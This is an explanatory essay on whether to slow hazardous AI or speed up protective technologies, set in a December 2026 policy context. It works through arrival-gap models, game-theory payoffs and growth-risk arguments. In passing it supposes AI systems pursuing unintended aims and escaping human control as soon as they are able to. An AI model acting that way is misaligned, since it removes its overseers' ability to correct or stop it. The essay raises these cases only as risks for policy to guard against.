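# Slowing dangerous AI or speeding up protective technologies: how to get defences first

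## Two ways to change which technology arrives first

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by changing the order in which inventions arrive. People who follow it try to delay technologies that raise risk and speed up those that lower it, so that each protection is in use before the danger it guards against appears. The term dates from 2002, when its author was thinking mainly of nanotechnology and biological weapons. Much of the recent interest concerns artificial intelligence.

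In AI, the danger is a hazardous capability, which is something an AI system can do that makes large-scale harm possible. The harm may come through misuse, as when attackers use a model to break into a power grid, or through loss of control, as when a model pursues aims its developers never intended and they cannot stop it. A protective technology is any technology that lowers the risk from another one. Suppose that AI models will soon be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that fast vaccine production would reduce the threat. A government could delay the danger by restricting what the models can do in biology, or bring the protection forward by paying for vaccine plants. Both options help the protection arrive before the danger, but they burden different people, and money or political goodwill used for one is not available for the other.

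### If everything gets invented in the end

A common objection to delaying any technology is that somebody will build it anyway. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a general version of this idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

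The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and doesn't specify which machine will provide them or when. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring one capability forward at the expense of another, but argues that the neglected capability still arrives later, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of long delays. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before helicopters existed. Charles Babbage planned a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

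Bostrom adds that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or it might be within reach, but people might never develop the one technology that provides it, even though other research continues. The conjecture also assumes that research as a whole doesn't stop, and it might. Finally, people who have a capability don't have to use it.

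History offers mixed evidence for the conjecture. Sandberg reviews many attempts to hold technologies back and finds that some bans worked better than others, though none was completely effective. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because computer code crosses borders so easily. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has mostly held. So have the bans on human reproductive cloning, which Sandberg thinks is because hardly anybody wants it. In his reading, bans work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, and when the incentives are strong.

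This record covers decades at most, so it cannot confirm the conjecture, which is about the whole future. It does support the more modest claim that a restriction can delay a technology for years without preventing it permanently, and that claim is more useful to anyone choosing a policy. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, makes a similar point against Bostrom's early pessimism about bans. He writes that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but that he still benefits from having them.

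The number of developers matters as well. Sandberg draws here on the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one actor can bring about a result that affects everyone. If a technology would do more harm than good, and each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of misjudging it and building it, the probability that at least one of them builds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5 per cent, this probability is 40 per cent with ten developers and 92 per cent with fifty. Developers can lower it by pooling their information, since their errors are then no longer independent.

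Protective work benefits from the same arithmetic. A vaccine or security tool can go ahead if a single funder sees its value, even if all the others wrongly turn it down. So as more groups enter a field, delay gets harder to maintain and protective projects become more likely to find funding.

### Why the order still matters

Bostrom's conjecture leaves room for policy. Even if humanity eventually obtains every important capability, he wrote, the results may still depend on the order in which the technologies arrive. Sandberg gives the example of the European voyages to the Americas. He sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long-range seafaring. Chinese records document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. Sandberg argues that if vaccines had come before the ships, the New World would have escaped its massive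 epidemics. The same technologies would have been invented in the end, but people would have had protection before they met the diseases.

A protective technology has arrived only when it reaches the people who need it. In this example, vaccines would have helped only if they had reached the people at risk, and the voyagers would have had to be willing to share them. Nielsen notes that withholding a vaccine from a group can turn the vaccine into a weapon, and he refers to accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox while relying on their own immunity.

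The arrival gap is the hazard's arrival date minus the protection's arrival date, so it is positive when the protection comes first. If a hazardous capability appears in 2030 and the protection in 2028, the gap is plus two years. If the protection takes until 2033, the gap is minus three years, and people are exposed for three years. Delaying the hazard by a year adds one year to the gap, and so does advancing the protection by a year. Narrowing a negative gap is worthwhile even if the protection still arrives second, because a shorter exposure leaves less time for harm to occur.

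Whether a defence arrives first depends on what counts as arrival. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences deployed before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers. This standard requires the defence to be in use, but allows the hazard to exist already in a single laboratory. A protection can be invented years before it is widely used, as happened with nuclear weapons. Permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, date from the 1960s. Sandberg reports that the American military resented them, that installation lagged for years after the order to fit them, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. An arrival gap calculated from the date of invention would have greatly overstated the actual protection.

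### From "retard" and "accelerate" to a principle for innovation policy

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a short section of *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up the implementation of helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. Nielsen also traces the term to this paper, though Sandberg credits the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

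He proposed this because bans are hard to enforce. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, he argued, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. Loose enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Policy can still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

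*Superintelligence* restated the completion conjecture and added that it matters when a technology is developed, "by whom, and in what context". Bostrom also noted that scientists often use the argument from futility against cuts to research funds, saying that others will do the same work, but almost nobody uses it when a government proposes to *increase* the funds. In his explanation, quoted at length in *Differential technological development*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, self-interest may account for part of this. But a country may also reason that a technology brings it a small benefit while spreading a larger harm over everyone, and that it might as well take the benefit because the harm will come regardless, which is what happens if every country reasons this way.

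The wording of the principle later changed from "implementation" to "development". Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives the book's version, which aims to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", with special attention to existential risk. Bostrom used this version again in a 2019 paper on the possibility that some invention would by default devastate civilisation. The change may not have been deliberate, since the 2002 paper also discusses rates of development. But it makes a practical difference in AI, because a company can delay implementation by keeping a finished model from the public, while delaying development means putting off training the model.

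Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into mainstream research on innovation policy. They started from climate change, where governments had already advanced low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from older ones. The paper's original abstract proposed a "responsible innovation principle", which called for using the ways technologies reduce one another's risks "by affecting their relative timing". The December 2023 revision claimed less for the approach, describing it as one lens among several and no replacement for broader governance. But it also widened the restrictive half, from delaying risk-increasing technologies to delaying or halting them. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), has a new name but keeps the main conditions, which are that people can anticipate what a technology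 will do and can change its timing. It finds that both are "sometimes viable".

### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and Sandberg gives an example of each. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. With carbon capture, for example, a power station still burns fossil fuel but has equipment that cuts its emissions. A defensive technology blocks the harmful effects without changing the basic technology, as seat belts do in cars. A substitute technology provides the same benefit at less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces electricity from coal or gas.

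The distinction helps show whose cooperation a protection needs. Carbon capture works only if the power station's operator installs it. Alignment, the effort to design AI systems that are motivated to behave well, is also a safety technology in these terms, and it works only if the developers of those systems use it. Nielsen observes that if one developer builds a system that respects human values, this does not make its enemies' systems respect them. A vaccine, by contrast, protects the people who receive it regardless of who released the pathogen. Substitutes work only if users are willing to switch to them.

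Deciding whether a technology is protective at all can be harder than deciding which kind it is. Nielsen collects cases on which well-informed people disagree. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield programme thought that it would make an American first strike more likely, even though a missile shield looks defensive. Some people count geoengineering as a protection against climate change, but Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and objects that a superintelligence which helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse.

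Even experts with every reason to look closely have failed to foresee how research would be used. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg tells it, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg still thinks some foresight is possible. People can judge a technology's effects more reliably when the risk follows from a defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear reaction, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for others to watch what it does. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the few companies that build them, meets these conditions unevenly. Sandberg thought it foreseeable that larger language models would enable new kinds of scams, but a model's behaviour under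 unfamiliar conditions is much harder to predict.

### The position in December 2026

AI is advancing fast enough for a few months' change in the arrival gap to matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold in a year, and a protection that slips by six months would face models with a horizon about three times as long. Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's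 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The heads of the leading companies have begun to discuss pacing in public, meaning deliberately moderating the rate of development without stopping for good. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic has since postponed the training of its next model. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September proposal, as Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and he points out that Anthropic is proposing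 to set the pace while it is in the lead.

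## Whether the case for defences first justifies slowing AI

People who agree that defences should come before dangers still disagree about whether to slow AI down. Some want companies and governments to hold back the most capable models until protections are ready. Others want to spend more on protections without restricting the models. Both groups can rely on the same argument for putting defences first.

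1. Unless AI research stops altogether, a given hazardous capability will probably arrive sooner or later.
2. Some protective technology would reduce the harm, provided people were already using it when the capability arrived.
3. The harm therefore shrinks as the protection arrives earlier relative to the hazard, which is to say as the arrival gap widens.
4. People can tell in advance, at least roughly, which technologies are hazardous and which are protective.
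5. Some government, company or funder can delay the hazard, advance the protection, or do both.
6. So that actor has a reason to do whatever widens the gap.

The choice between slowing dangerous AI and speeding up protective technologies arises only at the fifth step of the argument. The earlier steps don't favour either option, since a year gained through either widens the gap equally. Anyone who prefers one needs the further premise that it costs less, is more likely to work or has milder side effects. The conclusion is also only "a reason", which other considerations can outweigh. For example, closing every data centre in the world would widen the gap, but the argument alone is not enough to show that this would be worth the harm.

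The argument also implicitly assumes that changing when either dangerous AI or the defences arrive doesn't affect when the other arrives. This can fail because engineers build some protections with AI. If security teams use frontier models to find and repair software flaws, slowing all frontier models delays those repairs as well as the attacks, and the gap between them may not change at all.

### Reasons to speed up protections and slow nothing

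Forethought, a research organisation, has a programme to speed up AI applications that reduce the largest risks, such as tools for automated negotiation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, define it as differential technological development "specialized to accelerating (and not slowing down)" such applications. They grant that the general strategy could include slowing bad things, but give two practical reasons for leaving this out. Speeding up is more cooperative, because many people are earnestly trying to advance powerful technologies and will resent anyone who obstructs them, while nearly everyone welcomes help with beneficial applications. It is also easier, because one willing funder can start a protective project, while an investor who leaves a profitable field may be replaced by another.

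The second reason is weaker than it looks, because replacement can also undermine efforts to speed up protective technologies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that money spent on a helpful application may displace work that the market would have paid for anyway, in which case the tool arrives hardly any sooner. They suggest choosing applications that markets neglect. Similarly, a government that wants to slow a hazard can look for a capability that few others could supply if the main developers held back.

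Sandberg also leans towards "positive" approaches, which speed up protective technologies, though he accepts that slowing risky ones can be important. He argues that speeding up preserves the freedom to innovate and produces several defences, whereas a ban relies on one. He also thinks it is easier politically, because researchers fight any threat to their funding and are excited by new money. But he acknowledges that established industries have often won restrictions on their rivals. Canada's dairy lobby, for example, helped to keep margarine illegal from 1886 to 1949.

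A slowdown also withholds benefits. If AI would help to cure a disease, a two-year delay only postpones the cure for most people, but those who die in those two years never get it. Speeding up a vaccine or a security tool costs money but takes nothing comparable away from anyone. This difference is smaller for narrow restrictions, because a rule that stops one dangerous use of AI in biology withholds far less than a rule that slows every model.

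It is also hard to tell in advance which technologies are harmful. Sandberg recounts that when the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered, "No, it will make war impossible". He also describes the "Collingridge dilemma", in which people have most influence over a technology when it is young, before most of those affected have noticed it. A restriction may therefore come too early to be well aimed, or too late to work. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer, so they can support protections without settling that disagreement.

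But bad foresight is a problem for speeding up technologies too. A funder who pays for a supposed defence that turns out to help attackers has made things worse. Nielsen found that some well-informed people think brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others think they are obviously offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence people's minds. Anyone who won't restrict such a technology because its effects are too uncertain should also hesitate to subsidise it.

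### Reasons to slow hazards as well

Bostrom's definition includes both slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so anyone who cites it to support acceleration alone is using half of it. However, it does not settle whether AI is one of the technologies to delay, and Bostrom himself once wanted superintelligence early. The definition only describes what the strategy includes, and whether to use all of it in a particular case depends on the drawbacks.

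Nielsen defends imperfect bans as a partial solution and gives nuclear power as an example. Opponents never stopped it as a whole, but he finds it plausible that they stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, mostly without any law against them, by making development so expensive that companies gave up. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public opinion. He also points to ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced computer chips. In 2018, the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy.

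Under the ordering argument, a ban has to hold only until the protection is in use, so a ban that will certainly fail in ten years can succeed if the defence takes five. This weakens the objection to Nielsen that partial bans leak and that, for some technologies, one leak is enough. A better objection is that opposition can delay the wrong technology. Nuclear power, for example, can replace coal, which makes it a substitute technology in the terms used for climate policy, and Nielsen leaves open whether delaying it was good for humanity.

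The fullest case for slowing AI came from inside the field of AI safety, where for years hardly anyone had discussed it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) accused her colleagues of a double standard about ambition. In her caricature, they had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which outsiders found wildly ambitious. When this proved hard and somebody suggested stopping the dangerous machine instead, they objected that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. Grace guessed that some attempts to slow AI would be good, but her main claim was that the idea deserved serious thought.

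By slowing down she meant any of three things:

- AI progress in general becomes slower, for example because funding falls.
- People and money move from work that leads more directly to danger into other work.
- Developers halt certain kinds of work until they can be confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean permanently.

Moving researchers from capabilities to safety can both delay the hazard and advance the protection. Grace's colleagues already discussed this approach under the name of differential progress, but she saw no plan to slow AI itself, starting now.

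Grace collected the reasons for their reluctance, several of them from the blogger Scott Alexander. One was that a slowdown would hold back the careful countries and companies and let reckless ones win. She answered with a simple game in which each of two players chooses whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. She then added a chance that, if either player builds, both lose everything. The first player's payoffs are as follows.

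| First player | Second player | No risk of catastrophe | 50 per cent risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Passes | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Passes | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Building is always the better choice when there is no risk of catastrophe, as in an ordinary arms race, and never the better choice when catastrophe is certain. At a 50 per cent risk, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects the other to hold back. With these payoffs, copying is best when the risk is between 45 and 90 per cent. Grace says the numbers are made up, and the result is sensitive to them. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, copying becomes best at a risk of about 8 per cent.

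The model shows that a race is not inevitable. But if a player's rival has already decided to build, the player's best response is still to build unless the risk exceeds 90 per cent. The model also assumes that both players agree on how large the risk is. A developer who thinks the danger is negligible will behave as if in the first column, whatever the actual risk.

In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and capabilities, with half of one side's safety work also benefiting the other. She assumed that unaligned AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and that the rival put no effort into safety. The other side's best choice was still to put all its effort into safety and give up on finishing first, because this brought the rival, the likely winner, halfway to full safety. The result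 depends on the rival using that safety work, which a real rival may not do.

Another objection was that worldwide coordination is hopeless. Grace replied that countries often show similar restraint without a treaty, as they have with the genetic modification of humans. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics also shows that caution can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace answered the complaint that regulators do not understand AI by saying that ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually by accident, and that only speeding up a particular thing requires understanding it. This is true of a general slowdown, but a regulator who cannot tell defensive AI from hazardous AI will slow both.

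Alexander's last reason was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray the AI researchers whose goodwill the safety field needed. Grace pointed out that many of those researchers were worried themselves, with the median researcher in surveys giving AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Events have since weakened this objection further. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary. The chief executives' calls for pacing followed in September, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, though China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic". *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes a November proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,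 to coordinate a slowdown by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

The one good answer to Grace's charge of a double standard is that a badly designed slowdown can do wider damage than a failed alignment project. The failed project mostly wastes its own money, although it may also make the hazard arrive sooner. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists several ways a slowdown could do harm. International restraint may concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give ground to authoritarian governments. Poorly judged restraint may provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It may also create an "overhang", in which unused computing power and techniques build up and then produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities that society has had no chance to adapt to.

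Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, still favours trying hard for restraint. Safety work takes time, even when AI does most of it. In his view, opponents who admit that survival might require a slowdown but still rule one out are saying that, if it does, "our plan is to die". This is a strong reason to keep slowing AI as an option, but it doesn't show that any particular slowdown would work.

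### The risk that builds up while AI waits

Delay also carries risks of its own, because AI is not the only danger. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains this using the distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable condition. For example, each year without nuclear disarmament brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and is faced only once.

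Delaying superintelligence reduces its step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer, and meanwhile the state risks continue. If an aligned superintelligence could end those state risks, each year of delay prolongs humanity's exposure to them. Nick Beckstead made this argument in 2015, in a passage that Grace quotes, and concluded that faster AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks.

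The argument is strong only if the state risk is high. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. For the other risks, he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe per century, and all natural risks together about 1 in 10,000. These add up to roughly 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of the reduction from a year of alignment research. On these figures, the risk of nuclear war or an asteroid impact is a poor reason to build superintelligence sooner.

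Other new technologies are a better reason not to slow AI. McAleese uses Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers to estimate a combined risk of about 8 per cent this century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. He treats these as further step risks, which an aligned superintelligence might help people to pass safely if it came first. They would become a state risk if the means of mass destruction became cheap enough for anyone to acquire. His solution is to delay the other dangerous technologies along with AI, which would require far more coordination than slowing AI alone.

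All these numbers are personal judgements, and the one-point-a-year figure matters most. If alignment research lowered the risk by a hundredth as much, which is quite possible in a field with no agreed measure of progress, the risk from other technologies would outweigh that reduction and delay would raise the total risk. The assumption that a superintelligence would end the state risk is just as uncertain. Sandberg notes that some risks may be too hard even for a superintelligence to solve, and that its existence may create new ones. In that case the state risk would continue after the transition, and less would be lost by waiting.

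### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restriction for a different reason. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations take that long to adopt new tools and learn to trust them. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and think most of the danger comes from how people use AI. So they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs.

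They mainly oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who can get powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would expose all its users, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. Restrictions can also hurt defenders, because if developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, the people who protect power grids lose a useful tool, while determined attackers can train their own models.

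They prefer to put defences at the targets of attacks. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can still stop the fraud, and they worked against human fraudsters before AI existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to train a model limits freedom in a way that a grant for defensive research does not. This would supply the premise that the ordering argument lacks, and it would favour speeding up defences. Grace would answer that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else, so the question becomes how strong the evidence of danger must be before a restriction is fair.

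The resilience position's case against slowing AI is limited in two ways. First, many of its objections are about who may have a capability. A pause that applied equally to every frontier developer would not take existing tools away from defenders or leave the world dependent on one model, though it would be just as hard to enforce. Second, the position depends on AI being adopted slowly. METR's measurements of fast-growing capabilities do not directly refute this, because they measure what models can do, not how widely people use them. But attackers may adopt AI much faster than the hospitals and utilities they attack, because criminal groups do not need a committee's approval to use a new tool.

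Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their advice could backfire. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who adopt AI would be useful in any future. Releasing models openly and spreading powerful AI widely would promote resilience if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend these measures for now and want governments to be ready to change course. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, applies resilience to more diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, but does not change this advice.

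### When the argument does justify slowing

Slowing AI has its clearest advantage when more money cannot speed up a defence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention experiments that run on biological time-scales as work that will be automated late. A vaccine trial, for example, has to wait for immune systems to respond, however much is spent on it. If the hazard would arrive before such a defence could be ready, delaying the hazard may be the only way left to have the defence ready first. When a defence is short of money or staff, as much routine security work is, speeding it up is usually the better first choice because it avoids most of the drawbacks of restriction.

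For the case to justify slowing AI, protective technology must also keep advancing during the delay. This favours restrictions that leave defenders' tools alone, and it counts against a broad slowdown when the defence depends on the models it covers. Alignment researchers can use each month of delay productively if they can make progress on the models they already have. But if they need more advanced models to learn anything new, an early pause may waste time that would have been more useful later.

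Even then, the restriction must still delay the hazard once competitors have responded, and the reduction in risk must outweigh the lost benefits, the danger from other sources during the delay and any concentration of power. Whether these conditions hold will vary by capability. A government could reasonably restrict AI help with building pathogens but rely on faster software fixes to protect against ordinary hacking.

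Preparing to slow down is easier to justify than slowing down now. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", which gives governments and companies the option of restraint if stronger evidence of danger appears. Someone who doubts that a slowdown is needed today can still support these preparations if they think one might be needed later and that the means of monitoring and enforcing it would take too long to create in an emergency. The AI employees who wrote to the American government in July asked for this kind of option. The drawback is that whoever controls the brakes gains power over the whole industry and could use them for reasons unrelated to safety.

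## Calculating what each lever does to the order of arrival

A simple formula shows how much delay or acceleration it would take to put a defence in place before a hazard. Let *H* be the work that remains before the hazardous capability exists, and *D* the work that remains before people are using the defence, both in months at today's pace. Let *h* and *d* be the speeds of the two kinds of work, where 1 is today's speed. The arrival gap is then

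*G* = *H*/*h* − *D*/*d*

Suppose the hazard is 24 months away and the defence 36. The gap is 24 − 36 = −12 months, so people would be unprotected for a year. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows how several changes would affect the gap.

| Change | Hazard arrives (month) | Defence arrives (month) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| Defence work 50 per cent faster | 24 | 24 | 0 |
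| Hazard work a third slower, defence work unaffected | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| A developer responsible for a quarter of hazard progress stops | 32 | 36 | −4 |
| Both kinds of work a third slower | 36 | 54 | −18 |
| Defence work 59 per cent faster, with some spillover | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 |
| Defence work 25 per cent faster, hazard work a sixth slower | 28.8 | 28.8 | 0 |

Speeding up work on the defence by 50 per cent gains 12 months, and so does slowing work on the hazard by a third, but further speed-ups add less time while further slowdowns add more. Doubling the speed of defence work gains 18 months, only six more than a 50 per cent speed-up, and no amount of money can gain more than 36. Halving the speed of hazard work gains 24 months, twice as much as slowing it by a third, and a complete halt gains as much time as it lasts. For very small changes, the defence is the better target in this example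 because more work remains on it. A 1 per cent change in speed gains about 0.36 months on the defence and 0.24 on the hazard.

Changing the speed of research also takes a proportionally larger change in its computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which the speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of its computing power, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed. If both kinds of work followed this rule, defence work would need 2.25 times its present computing power to go 50 per cent faster. A government would have to cut the computing power used for hazard work by 56 per cent to slow that work by a third.

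A developer responsible for a quarter of hazard progress can delay the hazard by eight months if it stops completely and nobody else takes up its work. This still leaves a gap of −4. If the developer instead had a quarter of the computing power, then under the square-root rule stopping would delay the hazard by less than four months, to about month 28.

Slowing both kinds of work by a third multiplies both waiting times, and the gap between them, by 1.5. The period without protection begins a year later but lasts six months longer. Slowing all frontier AI carries this danger when the defence is itself built with frontier AI.

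Acceleration is less effective when protective work also speeds up hazardous capabilities, an effect called spillover. Suppose each 10 per cent increase in the speed of defensive work adds 1 per cent to the speed of hazard work. A 50 per cent speed-up then leaves the defence about a month late, because the hazard arrives earlier too. If *x* is the required speed-up, the two dates coincide when 24/(1 + 0.1*x*) = 36/(1 + *x*), which gives *x* = 0.59, or 59 per cent.

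The last row of the table combines the two levers at half strength. Slowing the hazard by a sixth gains 4.8 months and speeding up the defence by a quarter gains 7.2 months, which together close the gap. An actor who can make only half the change that each lever would require alone may therefore still get the defence in place on time by using both.

### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows either date to the month, so treating the gap as a range of possibilities is more realistic. Suppose that the gap follows a normal distribution with a mean of −12 months and a standard deviation of 12 months. The defence comes first only if the gap is at least one standard deviation above the mean, which has a probability of 16 per cent. Any policy that raises the mean by six months increases this probability to 31 per cent.

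Near the starting point, each month gained adds about two percentage points to the chance that the defence comes first. A month adds the most, about 3.3 points, when the two dates are expected to coincide. If the mean gap is −36 months, the defence has about one chance in 700 of arriving first, and another month adds almost nothing. A funder who only cares about which comes first should therefore spend where the expected dates are close and ignore cases where the order is nearly certain.

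The chance that the defence comes first is the better measure if the harm would be immediate and permanent, as when an AI system escapes human control as soon as it is able to. If harm builds up gradually, as with repeated attacks on hospitals' computers, the expected time without protection is more useful. In the example with a mean of −12, that time is 13 months, and the six-month shift cuts it to about 8.4. If the mean is −36, each month gained cuts it by almost a full month, even though the defence will almost certainly be late.

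Uncertainty about the gap also depends on how closely the two dates move together. If each date has a standard deviation of 12 months and their correlation is 0.5, the gap also has a standard deviation of 12 months. The defence's chance of coming first would be 24 per cent with no correlation but about 1 per cent with a correlation of 0.9, because a surprise that delayed the hazard would nearly always delay the defence too. A defence that relies heavily on frontier models is therefore unlikely to come first by chance.

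### When speeding everything up lowers the risk

Some economic studies of the speed of technology in general favour going faster. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the annual risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is the annual risk at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so it reduces the total as long as technology eventually becomes safe enough. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Similarly, making both kinds of work in the illustration 50 per cent faster would shrink the gap from −12 to −8.

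Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add to their model a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. A government that balances consumption and survival optimally therefore spends more on safety over time, and annual risk first rises and then falls. In their worked example, where the annual risk is now 0.1 per cent, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

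These results require everything that affects the risk to speed up together. In the paper's own counterexample, improvements in safety depend only on time, not on how fast other technology advances. The annual risk is the technology level multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time, and technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*. If *k* is below 1, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If faster progress pushes *k* above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain. Most decisions about AI resemble this counterexample more than the case where everything speeds up together, because money for data centres does little to speed up vaccine trials or new laws.

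There is also less reason to speed up if the danger consists mainly of step risks, because taking the same steps sooner does not by itself change the total risk.

In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in a world that already has dangerous technology, but it does not establish whether frontier AI is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

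Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks the narrower question of whether faster science is worth having if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He starts with a parent who could delay both the science and the danger by a year. The parent's child is born just as the danger begins, and a grandchild follows. If *d* is the extra annual chance of death and *U* is the value of a lifetime, the family loses about 2*dU* without the delay, but the grandchild gains about 0.125 per cent of *U* from higher income and 0.261 per cent from better health. The loss equals the gains when *d* is about 0.2 per cent a year.

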